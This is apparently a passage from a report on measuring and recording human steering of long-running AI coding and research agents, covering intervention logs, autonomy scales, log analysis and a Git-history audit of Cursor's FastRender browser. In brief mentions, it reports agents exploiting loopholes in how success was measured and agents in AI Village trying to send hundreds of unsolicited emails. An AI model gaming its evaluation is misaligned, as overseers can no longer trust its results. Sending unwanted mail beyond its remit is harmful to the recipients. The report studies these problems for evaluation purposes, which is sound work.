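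A smaller experiment in Kapoor and colleagues' survey did include such a comparison. The task was to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both Claude Code and Codex failed and exploited loopholes in how the researchers measured success. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could carry out multi-step calculations that were not in its training data. This is better evidence for steering than most because the task was the same in both conditions, but it is only one task.

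Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its own harness, and saw similar failures. This time the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The study still covered only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The team discloses as a possible bias that several members doubted beforehand that AI would soon improve itself without human help. They published the reviews so that others can judge.

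### Two browsers, with and without steering

The two browsers described earlier differed in how much steering their agents received. One person steering one agent built a browser in three days with 20,000 lines of code, while FastRender's unsteered swarm took about a week and wrote over a million. Both browsers could display real web pages. The comparison suggests but does not prove that one attentive person can replace hundreds of agents and 98% of the code.

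The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the projects differed in almost everything else too, including their harnesses and instructions. The small browser saved a lot of code by leaving text and images to the operating system, while FastRender was a test of a harness, not an attempt at compact code. The developer of the small browser had also seen what FastRender did well and badly. Both projects became known because they worked, and nobody knows how many people steered an agent for three days and ended up with nothing worth publishing.

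Lines of code are a poor measure because a million lines may contain a lot of duplication. A fair test would give every run the same specification, model, harness and budget, randomly choose which runs a person may steer, and compare how many web pages each browser displays correctly. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that FastRender cost between $10,000 and $50,000. At that price, three steered and three unsteered runs would cost between $60,000 and $300,000, excluding pay for the people steering.

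### How often people step in

Records of everyday use, which cover far more sessions than any experiment, show that people steer agents a lot. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, of 11,579 code-editor sessions, developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. In the other, of 6,000 command-line sessions, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits. The rest was not necessarily wrong or removed by hand, since an agent can replace its own code when the user changes a request.

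*SWE-chat* (2026) sorts recorded sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and corrects the agent's output in detail. Even in vibe coding, where people leave almost all the programming to the agent, these users accounted for 36.7% of sessions, while users who changed their goal partway through accounted for 4.6%. In vibe coding, at least, people seem to correct agents far more often than they change what they want.

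Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gave similar reasons for stepping in, mainly that the agent had misunderstood the task, done more than they had asked or gone in the wrong direction. Of those who had stepped in over misunderstandings, 66% wanted agents to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. How much freedom people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, so a count of interruptions partly measures the developer's habits.

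The number of human interventions can also fall without any improvement in the model. *Wink* (2026) describes a second agent that watches a coding agent and corrects it when it departs from its instructions. In a randomised comparison on a system that serves thousands of developers, engineers intervened less often per session when this second agent was running. The coding agent still received corrections, but from software that people had designed beforehand. Anyone who reports fewer human interventions should also say whether corrections from the harness have replaced them.

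### Why usage records mislead

People leave agents alone on tasks they expect to succeed and watch the rest closely. This selection effect can make steering look harmful even when it helps. In the invented figures below, steering improves the success rate on both easy and hard tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left alone | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
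| Agent steered | 10 of 10 (100%) | 54 of 90 (60%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

The last column shows a success rate 20 points lower with steering because the developer steered mostly hard tasks. The gap doesn't mean that steering lowered success.

The same problem affects the success rates in real records. In *SWE-chat*, a language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50, but people had chosen the tasks and corrected the agent during many of them, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents could succeed alone. In the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common problems was that the user had interrupted before the agent produced anything useful. Some of those users may have been impatient and others may have seen that the agent was going wrong, but the rating doesn't distinguish between these cases.

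Selection can also make steering look more effective than it is, for instance if people abandon hopeless runs early and put their effort into promising ones. Usage records are good evidence of what people do and why, but they can't show how much steering an agent needs unless researchers compare tasks of the same difficulty or assign the steering at random.

### How much steering each kind of task needs

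Agents building **programs with a full specification and tests** can often do without steering. On MirrorCode, models reliably rebuilt small programs with no human help during the run. On Feng and colleagues' harder tasks, automatic test results helped nearly as much as human guidance. For this kind of work, an hour spent writing better tests would probably help more than an hour spent watching the agent.

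When a run involves accounts, forms or publication, people mainly have to grant permissions and remove obstacles. This help doesn't reduce the model's credit for the product. People should still check what the agent enters on their behalf, because an invented phone number doesn't cause an error message.

When an agent builds a product for particular users, it can't work out every preference, however capable it is. People can state their preferences before or during the run, and either way the decisions are theirs. If they say nothing, they may not like what the model chooses.

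One well-timed intervention can matter a great deal when a large project stalls. Carlini's agents were stuck on the Linux kernel until he gave them a new way to divide the problem. Feng and colleagues' agents repeated the same failing command. No experiment has measured how often multi-day runs need such an intervention.

**Open-ended research.** The evidence for human direction is strongest here, although it comes from a handful of topics. Agents could write and run the experiments, but they were poor at recognising a meaningless result or a dead end. It is unclear how little direction would be enough. Someone could find out by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment and letting the original authors send the agent one message a day.

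## Recording human input: what to log, how to count it and what to publish

Any count of interventions depends on what somebody wrote down at the time. Almost every published open-world evaluation that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. A team can record interventions with little effort if it starts before the run, but it can't reconstruct most of that record afterwards.

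### Keeping the record

Before the run, someone should save a dated copy of the whole input package and publish its checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Without a dated copy, a rule added after a failure can look like part of the original instructions.

The agent may receive more than the project's files. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that instructions can come from the task, the harness and the model's provider, which makes it hard to work out later what the agent saw. The best record is therefore the complete first prompt that the harness sent, along with the model and harness versions, the settings, the tools and the spending limit. If the provider adds instructions that the experimenter can't see, the experimenter should note that they are missing.

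During the run, people should log every human act with its time, kind, reason and exact text. The kind can be one of the six kinds of intervention in the previous section. A log of messages alone would miss some acts, such as the new tests Carlini wrote to steer his agents. The exact text matters because "reported a bug" could describe either "the totals look wrong" or a full diagnosis. People should write down the reason immediately, because someone who knows the run succeeded may later remember a hint as a routine nudge.

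Anyone who changes a prompt or instruction file should save the old version and note why they changed it. Lin's list of forbidden libraries, for instance, came from watching an earlier run, and nobody could tell that from the final version alone.

The team should also count the runs it abandoned. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions, and reviewers could grade 200 of them. Of these, 137 were wrong, 50 were correct only under a reading that missed Erdős's point, and 13 answered the intended question. Nine of those 13 problems had already been solved in the literature, which left four new results. If the researchers had published only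 those four, readers could not have known whether the agent had tried four problems or 700. A software team should list each abandoned run with its cost, why it stopped and what people changed before the next one.

Anyone who edits the code by hand should save the edit as a separate commit under their own name. The same goes for edits to the tests and the harness, because changing a faulty test can turn a failure into a pass without any change to the program.

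### Six recommendations for long evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues drew six recommendations from their App Store run and their survey:

- State what capability the run measures and what would follow from success.
- Allow people to remove incidental obstacles, but record precisely when, why and how they step in.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Watch the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags anything odd.
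- Hold dry runs first.
- Report the cost.

The cause of each intervention matters most for deciding what to credit to the model, and identifying it takes some judgement. Kapoor and colleagues classed the crash of their harness as an infrastructure failure rather than an agent failure, and they say this was a judgement call. A reader who disagrees can reclassify the crash and recount, but only because the paper lists each intervention and its cause.

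A vague aim can cause as much confusion as a missing record. Kapoor and colleagues think this happened with Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser. Both projects gave strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that the product was good enough for everyday use. The compiler's enthusiasts and critics were partly answering different questions.

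Monitoring a run can add human input. In AI Village, an experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and a monitor might have caught this early. If a monitor raises an alarm and a person then corrects the agent, the log should include that correction, along with any the monitor sends by itself.

Kapoor and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary. Nobody has tested whether readers who see such a record judge an agent's autonomy more accurately than readers who see only the headline.

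### Nine interventions in ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) includes one of the fullest intervention records published so far. The agent spent about ten weeks trying to improve an image-recognition network. In each of about a hundred cycles, it proposed a change, wrote the code, ran the experiment and kept the change if the result improved. The work used some 2,400 hours of GPU time. The table condenses the paper's list of everything people did and adds a column that sorts the items by kind.

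| When | What people did | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Issued a brief with the question, design constraints, budget and workflow | Input package |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking on it repeatedly | Correction |
| Between phases 1 and 1b | Gave it access to research literature, required it to use this, and allowed changes to the code | New tools and direction |
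| Between phases 1b and 2 | Allowed a larger network, chose harder data and told it to retune the training | New direction |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out that progress had stalled and told it to put structural ideas before settings | New direction |
| During phase 2 | Made it read the whole research log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document | Correction |
| Between phases 2 and 3 | Required bold ideas and a check for novelty, and offered five example directions | New direction |
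| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K, a large standard collection of images | New task |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project after 18 more hypotheses | Stop |

Safdar and Saadeldin call all of these interventions strategic and say that the agent made every tactical decision, such as which experiment to run next. That may be accurate, but strategic decisions can contribute more than tactical ones. For example, when the agent stalled in phase 2, people noticed and decided where it should look instead.

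The five example directions show why a record needs this much detail. Safdar and Saadeldin report that the agent's phase 3 hypotheses came to include adaptations of all five, so they count the list as an intervention that shaped the research. One of the five was low-rank factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with smaller ones, and the leading design at the end of phase 3 used low-rank attention. The technique is well known, so the agent might have thought of it without the suggestion, but a reader who saw only the agent's experiments would have given the agent full credit for the idea.

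The first row may matter more than the other eight. The workflow told the agent to keep a change only if it beat the best result so far. Safdar and Saadeldin think this rule, rather than the model, explains most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps, because a bold redesign often does worse before it does better. A count of interventions during the run would not include this rule.

The table also lacks dates and exact text, giving only phases and summaries. People often changed several things at once. When the agent gained access to the literature, for example, people also changed the brief and allowed it to edit the code. Its results then improved, but nobody can tell which of these changes helped.

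### Interaction cards from mathematics

Mathematicians also need to record human input, but their task is simpler because a proof often comes from a few exchanges with an AI. Feng and colleagues propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists in order who contributed what. This is a shortened version of their card for a paper on independent sets, which are groups of points in a network with no two directly connected.

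| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| People | Asked for a proof of an inequality |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gave a fully correct proof |
| People | Asked about a harder extension |
| Aletheia | Gave an outline with the crucial ideas |
| People | Worked out the details and found simpler proofs |

The card also links to the raw prompts and outputs. Feng and colleagues suggest that authors publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the main new ideas whenever the AI's part was essential.

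They add a two-part label. A letter gives the division of work: H for mainly human, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous. A number from 0 to 4 rates the result's importance, from negligible novelty to a landmark. The independent-sets paper is C2, where 2 means publishable research. Another paper, whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia, is A2, although people posed its questions and wrote the final text.

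For software, it would be useful to rate the value of the result separately from the amount of human help. An agent can build something trivial without help or something valuable with a lot of it, and a single word like "autonomous" doesn't distinguish value from independence. A scale for the value of code might start at a demonstration, then move up to a program that passes hidden tests, code that maintainers accept, and finally software that people rely on.

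The card's format also works for coding runs, but the card has to begin with the input package. The mathematicians' questions were short, whereas a coding agent may start with a long specification, thousands of tests and a harness. The letters work less well, because a person may have designed a program's storage while the agent designed everything else. A label for each major part would be more accurate than one for the whole project.

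A card may also need to separate the contributions of different models. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini supplied a proof and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The mathematician acted mainly as verifier. Gemini's proof was not human input, but it gave Claude a complete blueprint that Claude shouldn't get credit for.

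A card can't replace the log. One of Feng and colleagues' cards describes their work on a generalised Erdős problem in five tidy steps, but when they later tried to repeat that work with another system, they found the original interaction "too messy to replicate exactly".

### What the usual counts miss

In an invented example, an agent spends 72 hours building bookkeeping software for a housing co-operative. People write a 9,000-word specification beforehand and send 14 messages during the run, totalling 420 words. Six contain only the word "continue", three deal with infrastructure problems and five steer the agent.

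| Hour | Words | Steering message, in summary | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | Totals are wrong when three flats share a bill | Correction |
| 9 | 22 | Support euros only | New direction |
| 37 | 120 | Store entries so that nobody can delete one | New direction |
| 46 | 85 | Imports fail because the program swaps day and month | Correction that includes the cause |
| 66 | 60 | Drop the phone version and repair the failing tests | New direction |

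The **number of interventions** depends on what the team counts as one. The team could correctly report 14 messages, 8 interventions if it leaves out "continue", or 5 acts of steering. Four messages about one failed login could count as four interventions or one. A count also gives "support euros only" the same weight as a message that explains a bug and its cause.

The longest stretch without a steering message is more informative than the average stretch. Any five messages divide a 72-hour run into six stretches averaging 12 hours, so the average adds nothing to the count. In this run, the longest stretch lasted 28 hours, from hour 9 to hour 37. But people sent four messages of other kinds in that time, and the longest stretch without any message was only 8 hours. Some of the 28 hours may also have been idle. If the agent stopped at hour 17 and somebody typed "continue" at hour 21, it did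 nothing for four of those hours.

**Words of human text.** The messages make up less than 5% of the 9,420 words people supplied, so anyone who reads only the messages will miss most of the direction. But word counts are a crude measure. The shortest steering message removed a whole feature, and a longer one might be mostly a pasted error report. A model may have drafted much of the specification, and the count leaves out tests and harness code.

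**Share of consequential decisions that needed a person.** This measure comes closest to what readers want to know, but it takes the most work. Someone has to define "consequential" beforehand, for example as any choice that users would notice or that would take more than a day to reverse. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 such decisions in the finished program. People settled 24 in the specification and 3 during the run, and the agent settled the other 13. People therefore made 3 of the 16 decisions left open by the specification, or 19%, and 27 of all 40, or 68%. A report should give both figures, because the first covers only steering during the run and the second covers all human direction.

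Even these shares show only who made each decision, but not whether the agent needed the help. The agent might have chosen the same storage format an hour later. To find out, the team would have to rerun the project from just before hour 37 without the message. Two reviewers may also list different decisions, especially those the agent made without mentioning them, so the team should publish the list as well as the percentages.

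### Levels of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed scales that describe the human role with a single number. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, rates agents from 1 to 5 by what the user does. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. At level 4 the user only approves actions or clears obstacles, and at level 5 the user can only watch or switch the agent off.

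The essay treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. Cursor's harness for its browser fits level 5 because nobody could steer the run, and it would still have been level 5 even if the browser had never worked.

To measure how much help an agent needs, the essay proposes an "assisted evaluation". The agent first works alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a person gives it approvals in the next round, then advice in the one after, and so on until it succeeds. This comes closer to measuring need than counting how often people stepped in. But each round is also another attempt, so on a single long task the agent may succeed in a later round by luck rather than because of the extra help. Only repeating each round several times would show whether luck or the help made the difference.

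Hasan and colleagues base their levels on what the agent has authority to do. At level 0 it is a passive tool, at level 1 it makes suggestions, and at level 2 it carries out assigned tasks. At level 3 it divides up work and starts new tasks, and at level 4 it changes how people and agents work together. On this scale, the workers in Cursor's browser project were at level 2, because planners assigned their tasks. Carlini's agents reached level 3 because they chose their own tasks, but not level 4, because he reorganised the work when they got stuck.

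*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades chemistry agents by the largest feedback loop they can complete without a person. Level 2 covers loops that run entirely on computers, level 3 adds physical experiments, and level 4 means choosing the scientific agenda. Nearly every coding agent in a long run would be at level 2, so this scale can't distinguish between such runs.

"Level 4" thus means three different things on these scales, so a level number is useless without the name of its scale. None of the scales measures the input package, so an agent that turns a 9,000-word specification into a program can get the same level as one that starts from a single sentence. A level can describe how people and the agent arranged the work, but it can't replace a list of what each contributed.

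### What a final score hides

The messages and the score together still leave out most of what happened in a run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a score properly without the log. In their examples, an agent may fix a bug because it understood the problem or because it found the finished fix in the project's history. One failed agent may have made a small typing error, while another deleted a whole branch of the project.

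They tested the idea on an airline customer service benchmark, where an agent has to follow company policy while talking to a simulated customer. They read logs with the help of language models, checked each question by hand, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. On average, 13 models had passed 20.8% of the tasks in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%.

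These two averages imply that the models consistently passed under 2% of the faulty tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents nearly always failed, so they were more likely to notice faults that lowered the models' scores than faults that let wrong answers pass. The corrected score could therefore be somewhat too high.

A complete log records a run's inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include all instructions, tools and settings. The execution includes every model response, tool call, result and error message. The outputs include the finished work, the grading rules and the grader's decision. To judge whether an agent cheated, a reviewer needs the full instructions as well as the agent's actions, because the same action may be allowed in one run and forbidden in another.

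### Reading 13 million tokens

A person can't read all of a long run's log. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that turns a log into a timeline. The software first extracts recorded facts, such as when people sent messages or when the main agent started a subagent, without using a language model. A language model then labels what the main agent was doing at each step, and a reviewer can trace any label back to the original text.

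They tried it on a run from the same project as the rejected research papers in the previous section. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the question about detecting harmful changes in tabular data. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from subagents. Writing and reviewing the paper took about three-quarters of the tokens spent on new work, while coming up with possible solutions took only about 22,000, which readers could not have learned from the finished paper alone.

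The log contained 57 messages from the human operator, most of them about permissions and infrastructure. The published account of the project's Opus 4.8 runs lists only three interventions. The log and the published account probably cover different runs, but the contrast still illustrates how much a count of messages can differ from a count of the problems people solved.

Pilditch and colleagues also checked whether the agent changed activity after a message. A new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages. They warn that this shows only that the two happened close together, not that the messages steered the agent. A rough calculation supports the warning. The timeline has 129 phases over 580 steps, so if phases began at random, about half of all messages would be followed by a new phase within three steps, compared with the 32% observed. Most messages came during a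 long opening stretch of setup work, when the agent changed activity less often.

Automated labels have several weaknesses. The model gave each step one main label, so it could miss an idea that came up while the agent was doing something else. Only two of the 580 steps were labelled as forming hypotheses, and Pilditch and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the agent rarely formed any. The model labelled every step five times and gave the same label all five times for about 82% of them, which measures its consistency but not its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 did both the original work and the labelling, so it may have missed the same things in both roles.

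Communication between agents was even harder to follow. The software found 922 occasions when one agent opened a file that another had written, but couldn't determine the purpose of 558 of them. It also missed some exchanges because it didn't read every shell command or direct message.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators define exactly what they are looking for, write rules for recognising it, and compare a model's labels with human labels on examples that were not used to write the rules. They concede that using a model to read the log introduces some of the problems it is meant to solve. But they argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the work recorded there, and costs less than doing more runs.

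Human input can be analysed more simply, because software can extract every human message exactly and one person can read 57 messages, with the steps before and after each, in an afternoon. The reviewer should then ask everyone involved about acts that the harness could not record, such as editing a file directly on the server. Anyone who publishes an automated analysis should keep the original log, the labelling rules, the model versions and settings, and the model's outputs, so that others can check the labels.

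### Publishing a log that contains secrets

Logs often contain passwords, personal data, customers' files or commercial code. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing or disguising such material and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. A team can take both measures without withholding the whole log.

The team should first cancel every password and access key that the agent used, because a search for secrets may miss one. It can then replace each secret with a consistent label, such as "access key 2" or "customer 5", so that readers can see when the agent used the same key twice. If the team deleted the secrets instead, readers might not realise that anything had been there.

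If a steering message contains confidential details, the team should remove only those details and keep a record of the message's time, kind, length and effect. For example, the redacted message "Use the method from [client document]" still shows that a person supplied the method. Deleting the whole message would make the agent look more independent than it was.

When most of the code is confidential, an outside reviewer can read the full log and confirm the published counts. Before removing anything from the log, the team should give the reviewer a checksum of the original so that nobody can later substitute a different version. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than trusting only the company that made the claim.

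### A run record to fill in

The first table describes the whole run. Anything unknown should be marked "unknown" rather than left blank.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test, and what will count as success | |
| Model, version and settings | |
| Harness, version, tools and permissions | |
| Input package: date, checksum and location | |
| Specification: length, and who or what wrote it | |
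| Instruction files, existing code, tests and reference programs | |
| Instructions the team could not see or save | |
| Earlier and abandoned runs: number, cost, and changes made after each | |
| Start, stop, idle hours and reason for stopping | |
| Cost of models and computing | |
| Human hours before, during and after the run | |
| Human acts during the run, by kind | |
| Longest stretch without any human act, and without steering | |
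| Consequential decisions made in the package, by people during the run, and by the agent | |
| Human edits to code, tests and harness | |
| Number of finished attempts, and why the team chose this one | |
| Log: location, method of analysis, and what the team removed | |

The second table needs one row for each human act during the run. The first row is an invented example.

| Time | Person | Kind | Reason | Exact text or change | What the agent did next |
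|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 14:05 | Engineer A | Correction | Tried the program and saw a wrong total | "Cleo's balance is wrong." | Found and fixed a rounding error |
| | | | | | |
| | | | | | |

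## Reading the commit history: what it proves about who did the work

Many teams publish a repository without any such record, so outsiders try to work out from its commit history who did the work. The history is strong evidence of what the files contained at each step but weak evidence of who wrote them, because Git, the version-control program most projects use, accepts whatever names and times people or programs give it.

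### What a commit stores

Each commit points to a complete snapshot of the repository, as O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts* explains. It also points to its parent, the commit before it, and Git works out which files changed by comparing the two snapshots. The rest of the commit is a message and a name, email address and time for both the author and the committer. Chan's *Context from commits* describes the author as the person who wrote the change and the committer as the person who put it into the project. They are usually the same person but can differ on large projects such as Linux.

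Git does not check the names, email addresses or times recorded in a commit. Anyone can set them for both the author and the committer, using six variables listed in Git's manual. Git also has an option that copies the author and time from an earlier commit. If nobody sets a name, Git takes it from the user's configuration or, failing that, from the computer's account name and network name. An agent on an engineer's laptop may therefore commit under the engineer's name without anyone intending to mislead.

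Git gives every commit an ID calculated from its contents, including its parent's ID. If someone alters an old commit, its ID changes and so does the ID of every commit built on it. A copy of the history saved on a known date will therefore expose later rewriting, but it can't show that the author names were correct when they were recorded.

Routine cleanup of the commit history also erases evidence of who did the work. Suppose an agent makes 40 commits to the expense-splitting program between Monday and Thursday, and on Wednesday an engineer rewrites the payment function by hand and commits the change herself.

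- **Squashing** combines several commits into one. If she squashes all 41 on Friday, the result has one author, and her repair no longer appears as a separate change.
- **Rebasing** replays commits on top of a different starting point. Git keeps the original authors and their times but normally records her as the committer, with Friday's time. ringo380, in *Commits and History*, lists this among the reasons why author and committer can differ. Someone who looked only at the committers would see 41 commits by an engineer, all within moments of one another.
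- **Sharing an account** removes the distinction from the start. If the engineer and the agent both work as "root", the administrator account on many servers, Git records the same name for both.

### The last 100 commits of FastRender

Cursor announced its FastRender browser on 14 January 2026 and linked to the repository. Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code did not compile. The newest version failed with 34 errors. embedding-shapes, the pseudonymous developer who later built the small three-day browser, ran `cargo check`, which tests whether Rust code compiles, on each of the last 100 commits, and all failed. GitHub's automatic checks had often failed too, and Cursor had not named a working commit that readers could use to reproduce its screenshots.

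The test is good evidence about those 100 commits, but it can't support embedding-shapes's other claims, that the browser had seemingly never compiled and that the agents had seemingly never run the compiler. FastRender had nearly 30,000 commits a week later, so the test covered about 0.3% of them, all from one end of the history. Lin has put the project's peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour and, in his interview with Willison, at thousands. At those rates, agents could have made 100 commits in six minutes or less, and a single error that nobody fixed in that time would have broken all of them.

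In the same interview, Lin explained that the design allowed for broken commits. If every commit had to compile, agents would have to wait for one another, so Lin let them introduce small errors, which usually disappeared a few commits later. Lin described "a stable rate of errors" rather than a growing pile. That could be true even if almost no commit compiled. Suppose the code contained an average of five unfixed errors at any moment, and that these arose independently. The chance that a given commit had none would be

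$$e^{-5} \approx 0.007$$

Fewer than one commit in a hundred would compile, although agents might repair each error within minutes.

Willison took a stronger position in a Hacker News thread that lumpa started, saying that the project could build the whole time, that agents constantly compiled it, and that people had misread the failing checks on GitHub. His claim that it could always build is hard to accept as it stands, because embedding-shapes had tested the build by compiling the code directly rather than relying on GitHub's checks, and Lin conceded that there had been build errors. Willison may have meant the agents' own working copies, which could have compiled even when the shared version did not. The agents were running `cargo check` when Lin demonstrated the system on 22 January, but that was after the criticism.

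According to the Hacker News discussion of the critique, an outsider got the published code to compile after two hours of repairs, although some pages took a minute to load. That suggests the code was closer to working than 100 failures in a row would imply.

### The repair and the changing names

Within hours of the critique, a newer commit passed `cargo check`. The critic, who posts on Hacker News as embedding-shape, confirmed this but noticed that the names and email addresses in the history kept changing, and that at least one commit came from a server rented from Amazon. The critic concluded that Cursor's staff had apparently "manually patched it up in the end", but this is an inference from the names, and nobody has established it.

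The server addresses have a harmless explanation. Git creates such an address from the account and machine names when nobody has configured an identity, as a commenter pointed out in a reply to Lin (wilsonzlin) on Hacker News. Lin's system also ran on several machines, which could easily have had different settings.

embedding-shape had a better clue. The name "root" appeared more than 3,700 times but "Ubuntu" only twice, and "Ubuntu" is the usual account when somebody logs in to one of these servers interactively. If that is what happened, a person was probably at the keyboard for those two commits. But the person could have edited the code, told an agent to edit it, or merged work that agents had already finished, and Git would have recorded the same name each time. Another commenter found a commit that seemed to involve Cursor's own agent.

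In his main reply, also as wilsonzlin, Lin said that he had merged a more recent snapshot of the system's progress and that this resolved the build problems. He added that the harness could occasionally leave the repository incomplete, and had done so at the time of the announcement. If his account is right, a human name should appear near the end of the history, because a person did the merging.

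The reply leaves out who or what fixed the errors in that snapshot. One commenter asked whether the fixes came from an agent working autonomously, an agent under direction, or a person. Another asked Lin to explain the names on the commits. No answer from Lin appears beneath either question. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin later wrote that the system made "the vast majority of the commits", which allows for some human commits but doesn't identify them.

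The evidence therefore doesn't settle who made the repair. If someone made it by hand after the run, that would not contradict the claim Goldman reported, that agents ran for a week without human intervention. But the model couldn't then get full credit for the version that compiled, which is the one Willison and others tried.

### Failed checks and borrowed code

The number of failed automatic checks can be misleading. A commenter in embedding-shape's thread looked at another of Cursor's experiments, an imitation of Excel called formula. GitHub listed 160,469 automatic runs for it, of which only 247 (about 0.15%) had succeeded. The commenter thought this was because the project had exceeded its spending limit. If so, most of the checks never ran, and the low success rate is not evidence of bad code. It is also not evidence about the browser, because it comes from the spreadsheet's repository.

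FastRender's own failed checks had other causes. embedding-shapes noted that some came from errors in the checks' configuration file, and Lin said the failing one was not a standard check. Compiling the commits was a much better test than counting failed checks on GitHub.

It was also easy to misjudge where the code came from. The `ecma-rs` folder held the JavaScript engine that Cursor described as custom-made. wilsonzlin explained that the folder was a copy of his personal JavaScript parser project, put there so that agents could commit to it more easily, and that they were developing the engine inside it. Crediting the whole folder to either him or the agents would therefore overlook his earlier work or whatever the agents added. Comparing the folder with his project as it stood on the day he copied it would separate the two.

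By 19 January, the build commands Willison followed fetched this folder as a submodule, which is a pointer to a separate repository. The main history records when the pointer moves but not the individual changes made there, so an auditor needs the separate repository's history too.

FastRender's use of outside libraries led to a similar dispute. nindalf found parts of the Servo browser engine and a JavaScript engine among its dependencies, and concluded that the browser merely called code that people had written. A dependency list shows only what a program may use. Another commenter who looked further reported that Servo's parts handled jobs such as splitting HTML into pieces and matching style rules, while the project had its own code for much of the layout. The developer of the layout library Taffy confirmed that FastRender used it for two kinds of layout. He thought the code for the older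 kinds looked custom-made, similar to Servo's but not the same, though he had not compared them closely.

Gregory Terzian, the Servo maintainer who criticised FastRender's code, also rejected the idea that the agents had only connected libraries or copied an existing browser. He thought the design was too strange for that, and his criticism is some of the best evidence that the agents produced it themselves.

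The repository includes code the agents didn't write, so its size doesn't measure their output. Buntz gives 3.16 million lines of Rust, including third-party code, test data and agents' scratch files, while Cursor claimed over a million and Willison about 1.6 million. Software Improvement Group, a company that assesses code quality, equated the 3.16 million lines with about 110 person-years of work. Some of those lines existed before the project began, so that estimate overstates the agents' contribution.

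### An audit in five steps

An auditor should first save a copy of the repository, including its submodules, and note the ID of the newest commit, because the code can change during a dispute. In the FastRender dispute, it changed within hours of the first complaint.

1. **Build a sample of commits.** The auditor picks commits at random from the whole run and compiles each with the compiler version and outside code it needs. If 100 random commits all fail, then probably fewer than 3% of the run's commits compile, because with a success rate of 3% the chance of 100 failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. This reasoning doesn't work for 100 consecutive commits, which may all contain the same error. A build can establish that a version works, but not who broke or repaired it.

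2. **List identities and time gaps.** The list should include author and committer, with both email addresses and both times. A steady stream of commits through several nights points to automation, and a new name just before a repair shows where to look more closely. Neither reveals who typed the code. A six-hour gap could mean that someone was rewriting the instructions, that a server had crashed or that the budget had run out.

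3. **Trace copied and imported code.** Useful places to look are the dependency list, folders of third-party code, and commits that add thousands of lines at once. The auditor compares each copy with the original and then checks whether the finished program calls it. A match can establish that the text existed before the run. It can't establish whether a person or an agent chose it, and the comparison will miss code that a model remembered from training and rewrote.

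4. **Compare changes to prompt files with turns in the work.** If somebody bans a layout library and agents start replacing it within the hour, the ban is the likely reason. The timing alone doesn't prove it, since agents may already have planned the change. The step also misses instructions kept outside the repository. After critics objected to FastRender's libraries, Lin wrote that he had begun removing many of them. The commits might show only the deletions, not the criticism that led to them.

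5. **Match commits to logs.** When an agent makes a commit, the log should contain the command and Git's response, which includes the new ID. A commit with no match came from outside the logged sessions, or somebody rebased it and gave it a new ID, so the auditor should also compare the changes themselves. This is the only step that can connect a particular change to a particular agent. It works only if the log is complete, and a matching commit may still contain a fix that a person dictated, which only the prompts would show.

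Cursor could probably settle the question of FastRender's repair with the fifth step, by publishing the logs of the sessions that led to the newer snapshot. The first four steps can narrow it down to a few commits but can't settle it.

### Labels for AI authorship

Developers can spare auditors some of this work by labelling an agent's contribution when it is made. The simplest label is a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the commit message, which some coding agents add automatically. The line is ordinary text, so anyone can delete it or add it to work the agent never touched. It also applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show whether the agent wrote every line or suggested one variable name.

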